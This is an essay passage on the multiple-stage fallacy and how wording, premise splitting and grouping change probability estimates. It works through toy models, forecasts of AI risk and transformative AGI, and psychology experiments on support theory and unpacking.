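Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam think the more basic problem is dependence between the stages. Whatever helps a candidate win at one stage tends to help at the next, and winning brings momentum. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes the same criticism and adds that Silver's choice of six stages, rather than four or seven, was arbitrary.

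An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate is a very strong campaigner, who would pass each of six stages with 90% probability. Otherwise the candidate is a weak one, who would pass each stage with 45% probability. The chance of passing the first stage is then just under 50%. But each stage the candidate passes is evidence that he is strong, so the conditional probabilities should rise:

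| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing, given the earlier stages | 50% | 53% | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |

These probabilities multiply to 6%, about four times what six even chances would give. After passing four stages, the candidate has a 59% chance of passing the last two, compared with 25% if each were an even chance. To get these results, the forecaster only had to start with a 10% suspicion that she was wrong about him.

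The later numbers in this table are hard to produce by intuition. Arbital notes that Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, and that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see one. It is easier to make the hidden cause a premise, as Carlsmith suggests doing in an exchange with Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, published as Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith writes that if Trump's chances depend on whether he is a really effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask how likely that is, and then allow separately for the possibility that he wins without being one. In the example, the strong candidate has a 53% chance of passing all six stages and the weak one has a 0.8% chance. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives the same 6%, and the forecaster doesn't have to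 imagine being surprised four times in a row.

Carlsmith found it harder to say what the hidden cause would be in his own argument. He suggests a fast or concentrated take-off in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". He sees little reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on how soon people can build advanced AI, or on how well society reacts. The premises may instead be connected through the forecaster's evidence. If someone doubts all six premises and then has to assume that the first three are true, she is imagining a world in which people more worried than she is have been right three times. She should take their view of the fourth more seriously, even if she still can't see what they got right.

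Carlsmith named one place where he might not have updated enough. Soares argued that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was somewhat sympathetic to this and was thinking of revising his fifth premise to make humanity more likely to lose power in worlds with that much damage.

### One in two to the n

Soares gives a rule of thumb for the second error, the avoidance of high probabilities. If people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n premises, their answers will be somewhere near 50%, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ:

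- six premises: (1/2)⁶ = 1.6%
- three premises: (1/2)³ = 12.5%

Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures and close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worries that the probabilities in the report result mostly from the fallacy.

A single answer of 5% is weak evidence for the rule, because someone who judged every premise well could also arrive at 5%. Two formulations of the same argument provide a better test, since the rule predicts that going from six premises to three will multiply the answer by eight. Carlsmith's answer instead fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. To reach 12.5%, he would have had to give the third premise of the shorter version 55% instead of 20%. But he chose the second set of numbers with the first in mind, so this isn't a strong test either.

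Soares also tried both formulations. Using his own concept of dangerous AI systems in place of Carlsmith's, he gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Later in the same document he gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He gave the first premise 85% both times, so the difference comes from the other two short premises, which merge the remaining five. He gave each of them 95%, but his separate numbers for incentives and difficulty, which the short premise on the difficulty of alignment combines, multiply to 90%, and so do the last three of his six numbers, which correspond to the short premise on disempowerment.

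The gap is 0.39 in log odds, three times the gap between Carlsmith's two answers, and it is in the direction Soares predicted before he did the multiplication. Soares knew which result would support his point, so his numbers illustrate the problem but aren't evidence of how common it is. He describes the numbers as off the cuff and thinks his real probability is higher than either result.

According to Soares, conditional probabilities should be extreme enough that nobody can lower the total by splitting the premises further. If a premise deserves 95% and someone splits it into ten equally likely parts, each part needs 99.5%. Someone who has read that experts are overconfident may be unwilling to write 99.5% ten times, but writing 90% each time lowers the whole premise from 95% to 35%. Arbital warns that knowing about overconfidence therefore makes people more vulnerable to the fallacy.

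### A toy model of cautious answers

A reluctance to give extreme probabilities doesn't always make the final answer too low. Consider a toy model that isn't based on data, in which a forecaster knows the correct probability of anything she considers but moves it one fifth of the way towards 50% when she answers. If the correct probability is q, she gives 0.1 + 0.8q, so she answers 86% when she should answer 95%, and 34% when she should answer 30%.

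She judges an argument by assigning a probability to each of the six premises, by merging them in pairs and assigning a probability to each of the three merged premises, or by estimating the probability of the outcome directly. In each row of the table, all six premises have the same correct probability.

| Correct probability of each premise | Correct total | Six premises | Three merged premises | Direct estimate |
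|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 40% | 56% | 69% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 10% |

Yudkowsky is right about the top row. Every stage is likely, but the forecaster slightly underestimates each one, and the six small errors lower her answer from the correct 73.5% to 40%. The direct estimate is the most accurate there. In the bottom row, all three estimates are too high. The direct estimate is the least accurate, at about 140 times the correct figure, while the six-premise estimate is only about twice as high as it should be.

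Using more premises lowers the answer in every row. This holds generally in the model. If she splits a premise of probability q into two equally likely parts, each part has probability √q, and her answer for the premise falls by

0.09 − 0.16√q + 0.16q

which is always between 5 and 9 percentage points. Splitting is an improvement if her answer was too high to begin with, as it is for a direct estimate of anything rare. If she goes on splitting, the answer will eventually be too low. In the middle row this happens somewhere between three premises and six.

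The probability of the stages, as well as the rarity of the outcome, therefore determines whether a long list gives too low an answer. For example, an event with a 1% chance could depend on twenty stages that each have a 79% chance. The forecaster in the model would estimate each stage at 74% and multiply these estimates to get 0.2%, a fifth of the correct figure.

The 10% in the bottom row is unrealistic, because this forecaster can never give any event less than 10%, and real people do. We can fix that by having her report four fifths of the correct log odds, which moves her answers towards 50%. The six premises at 95% then give 58%, the three merged ones 63% and the direct estimate 69%. At 30%, the results are 0.15%, 0.25% and 0.31%, compared with a correct answer of 0.07%. The differences are much smaller than before, but long lists still make likely outcomes look too unlikely, and direct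 estimates still do worst on the rare event.

The original model can also be applied in reverse to Carlsmith's numbers. If he were a forecaster of this kind, his 65% would stand for a correct 69%, his 80% for 87.5% and his 40% for 37.5%. The model can't produce his 95%, so that premise is treated as 100%. The corrected product is 5.8%, close to his 5.1%, because his premises lie on both sides of 50% and the corrections mostly cancel. This kind of caution could not have turned a risk like Soares's 69% into 5%.

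Carlsmith's shorter version doesn't fit the model either. A forecaster who moves everything a fifth of the way towards 50%, and who gave his last three premises 65%, 40% and 95%, would give about 31% to a premise that merges them. Carlsmith gave it 20%. If his numbers are much too low, he more likely didn't update enough on the earlier premises or was too optimistic about some of them. He doubts that ignored routes explain much, and says in his replies to Soares that scenarios in which one of his premises is false don't seem to account for anything close to half of the risk.

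### What a short list can hide

Merging premises also has a drawback. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide "conjunctiveness", meaning how many separate things have to happen. He adds that biases in one method of estimation don't show that another method is better.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating this should break it into parts, because it requires several unlikely and mostly unrelated things. He thinks more ordinary forecasts can have the same structure without looking like it, such as a detailed prediction of how some technology will develop over the next five years. He also thinks that each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and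 that a good formulation has as many premises as the argument needs. He thinks three is close to the minimum for his own argument, because reasonable people can be unsure about each of the three premises for different reasons.

Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive. But "true conjunctiveness" gives a forecaster no procedure for choosing the number of premises. Carlsmith calls that choice a matter of taste, and two people with the same beliefs but different tastes could get different answers.

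The programmer Jeff Kaufman has defended long lists more directly. He had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that people in the future could revive him after his body had been frozen at death, by listing what could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that other routes added little, since he put physical revival without scanning the brain below 0.1%. He adds that he hadn't been looking for a low number. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a threshold above which he would sign up.

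He concedes that it is hard to think as if one had watched the earlier stages succeed, and he regards that as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also concedes that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He reduced that in a later version, but Yudkowsky still objected to the model. In the first version, cautious answers decided the result because each vague category got its own modest probability and these added up.

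Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because listing the steps makes people consider each one and counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also points out that the evidence against it consisted of two examples chosen by Yudkowsky, one of which was Kaufman's own post. As a counterexample, he offers the conversion funnel, which businesses routinely use to estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people complete each step. He says this does much better than guessing the overall rate.

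A funnel, though, is close to the best case for multiplying probabilities. A company can measure what share of people who open a form complete it. That share is already conditional on their having opened it, so nobody has to imagine an unprecedented event first. The example therefore supports multiplying when there is data for each stage, and neither Silver nor Carlsmith had such data.

### Ten factors for transformative AGI by 2043

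In their essay competition entry *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the longest chain of premises in this debate. They multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it, to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They call this transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), and stress that it is a much higher bar than superhuman AI that is expensive to run.

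| | Premise (by 2043) | Premise probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | They find a way for AGI systems to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | Running such a system costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4 | Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
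| 5 | Production of chips and electric power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6 | Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7 | Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8 | Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9 | Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10 | Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Ten premises at 50% each would give 0.1%, so the result is four times what Soares's rule predicts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that getting above 10% seems to require probabilities that feel unreasonably high, but ten premises averaging 79% are enough, and 79% isn't startling for one premise. It feels unreasonable only when someone has to write it ten times, which is the reluctance Yudkowsky describes.

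But running the toy model backwards on these ten numbers, with the 95% again counted as 100%, gives a corrected total of 0.28%, lower than the published 0.40%. Three of the ten are below 50%, and a forecaster who avoids extremes would have set those too high. In particular, the model would lower the 16% to 7.5%. So if 0.4% is far too low, avoiding extremes isn't the reason.

Critics focused on what the premises mean and on how far the later ones take account of the earlier ones. In the discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms covered. The case for it relied on the many ways complicated projects go wrong in practice, so it looked like an estimate of whether the whole project was feasible. Yet later premises lowered the total again because the algorithms might learn too slowly. If the first premise already includes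 the doubt about learning speed, the second should be close to 100%, and the total rises to 1%.

A second dispute was over how much help to expect from AI on the way. If researchers have invented AGI algorithms, AI might also speed up the work on robots, chips and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that an AGI can't help to build the computing resources needed to create it. They can condition only on its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or expensive human-level systems, and they don't expect these to bring an explosion in factory construction. Their own definition weakens this reply, because if transformative AGI is a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AI, the expensive kind could be available to help for years beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote on the same forum that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to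 AGI, and regards this as among the most important considerations in forecasting it. If AI assistance raised the third, fourth and fifth premises to, say, 50%, 80% and 80%, the total would be 2.9%.

Read literally, the five premises about derailment are conditional on robots already being cheap and plentiful and chip production having already expanded massively. In such a world, a war or depression severe enough to stop progress has almost certainly not happened, so these premises should be near 100%, and the total would be about 1.1%. The lower numbers make sense if the first five premises are forecasts for a world without derailments. Multiplying those forecasts by the 38% chance of such a world is then correct, but this makes the first five premises conditional on the derailment premises, which reverses the stated order.

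Each of these three changes alone leaves the total below 3%, a level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already considered unlikely. Together, they raise it from 0.4% to 19%. The values of 50%, 80% and 80% are only illustrative, and a reader may reject any of the changes. But in a chain of ten premises, a few disagreements that each seem minor can change the answer almost fiftyfold.

About three of the twenty years have passed, and none of the ten premises is settled. No war, pandemic, depression or law has derailed AI development so far, but this barely changes the estimate. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, three safe years raise the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 44%, and the total from 0.40% to 0.46%.

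The technical premises have changed more, as the falling price of language models shows. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $60 per million written for GPT-4. In August 2025, it charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a far more capable model. GPT-5 often writes many more tokens before it answers, so the cost of a finished task has fallen less than these prices suggest, and neither price is the cost of an hour of human-equivalent work. Still, someone judging the third premise today would have reason to put it above 16%. Doubling that premise alone to 32% would double the total to 0.8%, still under 1%.

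## How wording and grouping change people's probabilities

Splitting a premise gives a forecaster more numbers to multiply. But describing an event in more detail, or grouping its causes differently, can also change the probability people give it, even when they aren't asked to multiply anything. Psychologists have measured these effects since the 1970s, mostly with everyday risks. Their results help predict which formulations of an argument will produce different probabilities, and which will produce similar ones even though the underlying judgements are wrong.

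### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, sorted into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people read a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many out of 100 delayed starts each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw versions with three branches removed.

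Pruning a branch doesn't stop its faults from happening. They now belong under "all other problems", so the share of that category should rise by whatever the full-tree group gave to the missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those of professional mechanics who did the same task:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "all other" | Actual answer |
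|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". The first pruned tree left out branches to which they had assigned 39% of failures, but the share for "all other problems" rose by only about 6 points. Students who saw the pruned tree spread the rest over the remaining branches, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

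The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than that, moving about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all category, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. With so few mechanics, though, the difference could be partly luck. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

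*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people make the "other" category too small when a fault tree leaves out causes. People may not think of causes they can't see. They may be unsure where the categories begin and end, and so count a missing cause under a branch that remains. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree not to have left out anything important. That trust can be quite reasonable when a stranger drew the tree, but it doesn't justify a small "other" category when the forecaster wrote the list herself.

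In a follow-up experiment by Fischhoff's group, people who saw a fault tree with some causes removed also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list of causes can therefore lower people's direct estimate of a failure as well as distort how they divide the probability among the causes.

In an argument about a catastrophe, the catch-all category covers scenarios that the premises exclude. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his 5.1% for them, and these experiments give some reason to suspect that he added too little. He could check by giving separate probabilities to systems built without strong incentives, systems deployed by accident, and systems that seize power without meeting the APS definition. If the total came to four percentage points, he would have to decide whether listing the scenarios had reminded him of real dangers or only made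 him overestimate small ones.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggest that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

Each hypothesis has some *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

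P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Someone who finds the evidence for A three times as strong as the evidence for B gives A a probability of 75%.

The theory's other assumption concerns *unpacking*, which means replacing a general description with a list of specific cases. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use the example of homicide. "Homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" describes the same events as "homicide", but it will usually have at least as much support. If people judge the two cases separately, the supports may add up to more still:

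s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

The list may do this by reminding people of cases they had overlooked, or by drawing more attention to cases they already had in mind. Remembering overlooked cases would usually improve a forecast, but paying more attention to familiar ones gives no new reason to change it. Discussing a remote danger can have the same effect. Slovic and colleagues describe how molecular biologists publicly raised hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA research, and how people in the debate that followed forgot that the risks were hypothetical.

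Doctors show the unpacking effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, but the second group gave a total of 69% to the same possibilities, which were now split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

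The same researchers then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the groups' estimates add up to 164%. All four groups also gave estimates higher than the rates reported in the medical literature.

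Koehler and colleagues measure this effect with a discounting factor, w, which is the support for "any other outcome" divided by the total support those outcomes would have if people judged them one by one. If w is 1, people take full account of the outcomes they aren't asked about. If four outcomes have equal support and w is 0.5, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

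The Tel Aviv averages imply a w of about 0.41, assuming w was the same for all four outcomes. Removing that discount changes the four probabilities to 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%, so the chance of dying in hospital falls from 14% to 6%. For rare events, such a discount multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Someone whose evidence supported a 2% risk of catastrophe would answer 4.7% if she applied the same discount to the many ways things might turn out well.

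Koehler and colleagues also found that w depends on the evidence. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford about imaginary students who were each known to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The only clue was a course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of one major at a time, and the four questions about a course didn't appear together. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

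The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which fit all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics, which fit none of them well. Evidence that supports every possibility equally shouldn't change any probability. Koehler and colleagues think that people pay less attention to the alternatives when the possibility they are judging has strong support. They model this as w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. If they are right, a forecaster who reads a convincing case for each of several incompatible futures may give every one of them too high a probability.

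The formula is only approximate because it assumes that the support for a hypothesis doesn't depend on what people compare it with. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* reports systematic violations of this assumption when participants judged a cyclist's chances in a simulated race. The physicians' figure of 0.41 therefore shows roughly how large the effect can be, but isn't suitable for correcting other forecasts.

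### Why reversing a claim may reveal nothing

Under the support formula, someone who checks a forecast by reversing its wording will always get two probabilities that add up to one, however badly they have judged the evidence, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students in Toronto, using the same heart attack patient. Half the students judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so someone checking only these two numbers would find almost nothing wrong. But when the physicians in Tel Aviv judged three ways of surviving separately, their answers added up to 150%. The physicians and students differed in experience, but that can't explain a total far above 100%.

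Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 experiments on compound events contain another error that would survive a change of wording. People could choose between bets, including these:

- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, returning it each time (48%)
- drawing one red marble from a bag in which half are red (50%)
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (52%)

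Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, although the first was the least likely to win and the third the most likely. They overestimated the chance that several things would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

These two mistakes are the same one, because failing to draw seven reds from the first bag means drawing at least one marble of the 10% colour, which is the situation in the third bet. A person who gives the first bet a 60% chance and the third a 40% chance is coherent but wrong about both. If she judged a catastrophe that needs seven likely steps in the same way, she would overestimate the danger under negative wording and underestimate the chance of escape by the same amount under positive wording. She could correct the error by multiplying the premise probabilities, but not by asking the opposite question.

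*The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* offers another reason why reversed answers agree. Someone who has to give a number in effect divides a 100-point scale between two hypotheses, which draws attention to the alternative and makes it more likely that both sides get equal weight. A forecaster might therefore worry more when reading about ways to disaster than when reading about ways to safety, and still give numbers that add up to 100%.

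Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which people's probabilities instead add up to less than 100%. In one example, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol has a lower freezing point than petrol, while others judged how likely it was that petrol has the lower one. Most people can think of little evidence for either statement, and the average probabilities added up to less than 100%, although one of the statements is almost certainly true.

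A forecaster may likewise have few specific reasons to expect that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070, which would be unprecedented, and few to expect that humanity will keep control. To find out whether she does, she should write the opposite of her claim as a positive statement, such as "Humanity will keep control through 2070." If she writes "AI systems will not disempower humanity," she may just subtract her first probability from 100% instead of considering why humanity might keep control.

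### When more detail raises or lowers a probability

Unpacking an event into a list of cases doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical cases made no difference to the judged probability, while listing untypical ones lowered it. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both describe the same deaths.

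People in these experiments seem to have judged the category mainly by the listed cases, even though "some other natural cause" included heart disease and cancer. The effect support theory predicts also doesn't appear for typical cases, perhaps because people already think of those without help. Support theory in its original form can't explain either result.

These findings matter when someone adds examples to a premise. A forecaster who judges the premise "AI systems do over a trillion dollars of damage" may think of attacks on banks and power grids. If she adds "by disrupting shipping insurance or in some other way", she may give the premise a lower probability even though the new wording rules nothing out, because shipping insurance is a poor example of what she was worried about.

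Adding a detail that rules out some possibilities can make an event seem more likely, even though it can't make it more likely. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found this among both lay people and experts in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*.

One of their experiments took place at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension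 together. The combination was therefore rated more than three times as likely as the suspension, although it can't happen without the suspension.

Adding steps to a story tends to raise its estimated probability when people judge the story as a whole. The multiple-stage fallacy, in which extra steps make an event look less likely, tends to occur when people calculate the probability from separate premises. The analysts in Istanbul judged the whole story at once, and the invasion gave them a reason why relations might break down. If they had estimated the chance of an invasion first, then the chance of a suspension given an invasion, and multiplied the two, the extra step could only have lowered the result.

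The experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. Those who saw only the suspension may have forgotten about Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low. Those who read about the invasion may have found the story too convincing. A forecaster who gets this result with her own numbers should ask how else relations could break down without an invasion. If she can think of several ways that are at least as plausible as the invasion, she has to raise her estimate for the suspension well above her estimate for the invasion story, or lower the latter.

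### The pull towards equal shares

Support theory explains people's answers by the evidence that comes to mind. In 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that the number of categories has its own effect. People start by giving every category on a list an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, which Fox and Clemen call *partition dependence*.

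The doctors gave gastroenteritis close to an equal share of the total on both lists. They gave it 31% on the short list, where an equal share among three lines is 33%, and 16% on the long list, where an equal share among six lines is 17%. But they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, so they can't have been dividing the total evenly.

Reminding people of other diagnoses could also explain why the probability of gastroenteritis fell, since appendicitis is an obvious diagnosis that the short list didn't name. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could split a category without telling people anything new, for instance by listing gastroenteritis separately for patients born in the first and second halves of the year. A pull towards equal shares would still raise the combined probability, but reminding couldn't. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of their fault tree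 seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

A premise that is either true or false has two categories, so people's probabilities are pulled towards 50%, as the cautious forecaster's were in the previous section's toy model. People's estimates are also pulled towards the middle when they have no list of categories to divide probability among. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, American students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. They put botulism at 183 deaths, when the correct figure was 2, and heart disease at about 24,000, when it was 738,000. In general, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Their estimates were pulled towards a number somewhere in the middle of the range they were considering, rather than towards 50%, since each cause kills only a small fraction of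 the population.

### Percentages, counts and odds

The form of the answer also matters, sometimes far more than the choice of premises. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. The first group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition died. The second learned how many people had the condition and estimated how many of them died. The third estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and the fourth learned how many had died and estimated how many had survived. The table converts the typical answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

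| Condition | Correct rate | Deaths per 100,000 | Survivors per death | Number who died | Number who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1 | 393 | 26 | 6 | 511 |
| Asthma | 33 | 155 | 14 | 12 | 599 |
| Diabetes | 800 | 487 | 52 | 101 | 5,666 |
| Heart attacks | 16,250 | 13,011 | 131 | 3,666 | 27,477 |
| Cancer | 37,500 | 10,889 | 160 | 10,475 | 21,749 |

For diabetes, the highest answer is 109 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.7 in log odds. That is roughly twice the range over which Carlsmith's central estimate moved with his mood. The gap seems to come from the kind of number each group had to produce. It can't come from thinking about survival instead of death, because both groups estimated survivors. People asked for survivors per death apparently wrote numbers that were too large for deadly conditions. Their answer for cancer amounts to over 600 survivors for each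 death, when the correct figure was less than two.

No question format was best for every condition. The format that produced the lowest answers was the most accurate for influenza, while the one that produced the highest was the most accurate for cancer. A forecaster testing the effect of her premises should therefore use the same format for both formulations. Otherwise she might answer "2%" in one and "1 in 5,000" in the other, and blame the premises for a difference that comes from the format. She can test the effect of format separately by answering a single premise in both formats.

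Odds make extreme probabilities easy to write, which could help people who are reluctant to write 99.5% or 0.1%. But people may give odds that are too extreme. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. More than half of their odds were above 50 to 1. Only 73% of the 1,180 answers given odds of exactly 100 to 1 were correct, and 90% of the 157 answers given odds of a million to one were correct.

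A second group of 40 people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on how to express uncertainty as odds. They gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers, and 83% of those answers were correct. This was an improvement, but still far below the 98% that odds of 50 to 1 require. These results also limit what we can conclude from the complaint that people avoid extreme probabilities, because the same person might be too cautious when writing percentages for six premises and too confident when giving odds.

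*Support Theory* reports that unpacking affects judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability. A forecaster might therefore reduce its effect by asking in how many of 1,000 futures like ours a premise would come true. If the event has no precedent, though, she has to imagine those futures, and her answer may be no better than her original probability.

### Unpacking disaster and safety separately

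These findings suggest a better test than reversing the whole claim. The forecaster writes two lists, each covering all possible futures. The first names several kinds of disaster and puts all safe outcomes on one line. The second puts all disasters on one line and names several kinds of safe outcome. On separate occasions, she divides 100% among the lines of each list. She then compares the two totals for disaster.

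The table shows how someone would answer if, on reflection, they judged the risk to be 1% but their answers gave a 5% weight to equal shares. The weight is invented, and the calculation ignores any new possibilities that the lists bring to mind.

| Lines for disaster | Lines for safety | Equal share for disaster | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.45% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 1.45% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 5.12% |
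| 5 | 5 | 50% | 3.45% |

If she reverses the first row and asks herself about safety, she answers 96.55%. This is consistent with her 3.45% estimate of the risk, but that estimate is still more than three times too high. The lopsided lists give 1.45% and 5.12%, which shows that the grouping affects her answers. Expanding both sides equally gives 3.45% again, so a balanced list alone would not have exposed the problem.

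Support theory predicts a difference in the same direction, because naming either the disasters or the safe outcomes adds to the support for whichever are named. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. They think that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence.

Each line in these lists should exclude the earlier ones, as in any list of routes, and each side needs a line for anything the forecaster hasn't thought of. Typical cases should come before strange ones, given what Sloman and colleagues found. For the disaster side, Slovic and colleagues' list of what experts tend to overlook is a useful source of prompts: human error, slow cumulative damage, people taking more risks because of a safety measure, and a single cause that disables several safeguards at once.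 At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

Carlsmith's longer positive version already includes the safe outcomes, but a forecaster judges them one at a time, as yes-or-no questions. If people's answers to such questions add up to 100%, she could judge his positive premises without having seen the negative ones and still get a matching result. She would learn more by listing his six safe outcomes with the catastrophe, dividing 100% directly among all seven, and comparing her shares with those his premise probabilities imply. If she accepts those probabilities but gives the catastrophe 12% on the list instead of 5.1%, she can see which safe outcomes got smaller shares than the premises imply and go back to the corresponding premises.

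## Counting steps to disaster or steps to safety

Carlsmith's six premises describe a path to catastrophe, and humanity avoids that path if any one of them is false. Several of his critics think the list should describe the path to safety instead. In their view, safety requires many things to go right, so a forecaster who lists the requirements for disaster has biased the answer before choosing any probabilities.

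### Is 5% a cautious estimate?

When Carlsmith announced his draft, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there won't be a catastrophe, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". He thought people wrongly treat high probabilities of catastrophe as extreme and low ones as conservative, when 5% and 95% are equally bold. The world seemed to him to be heading for this catastrophe unless something surprising happened. If so, he wrote, a careful study shouldn't leave anyone 94% sure of the opposite.

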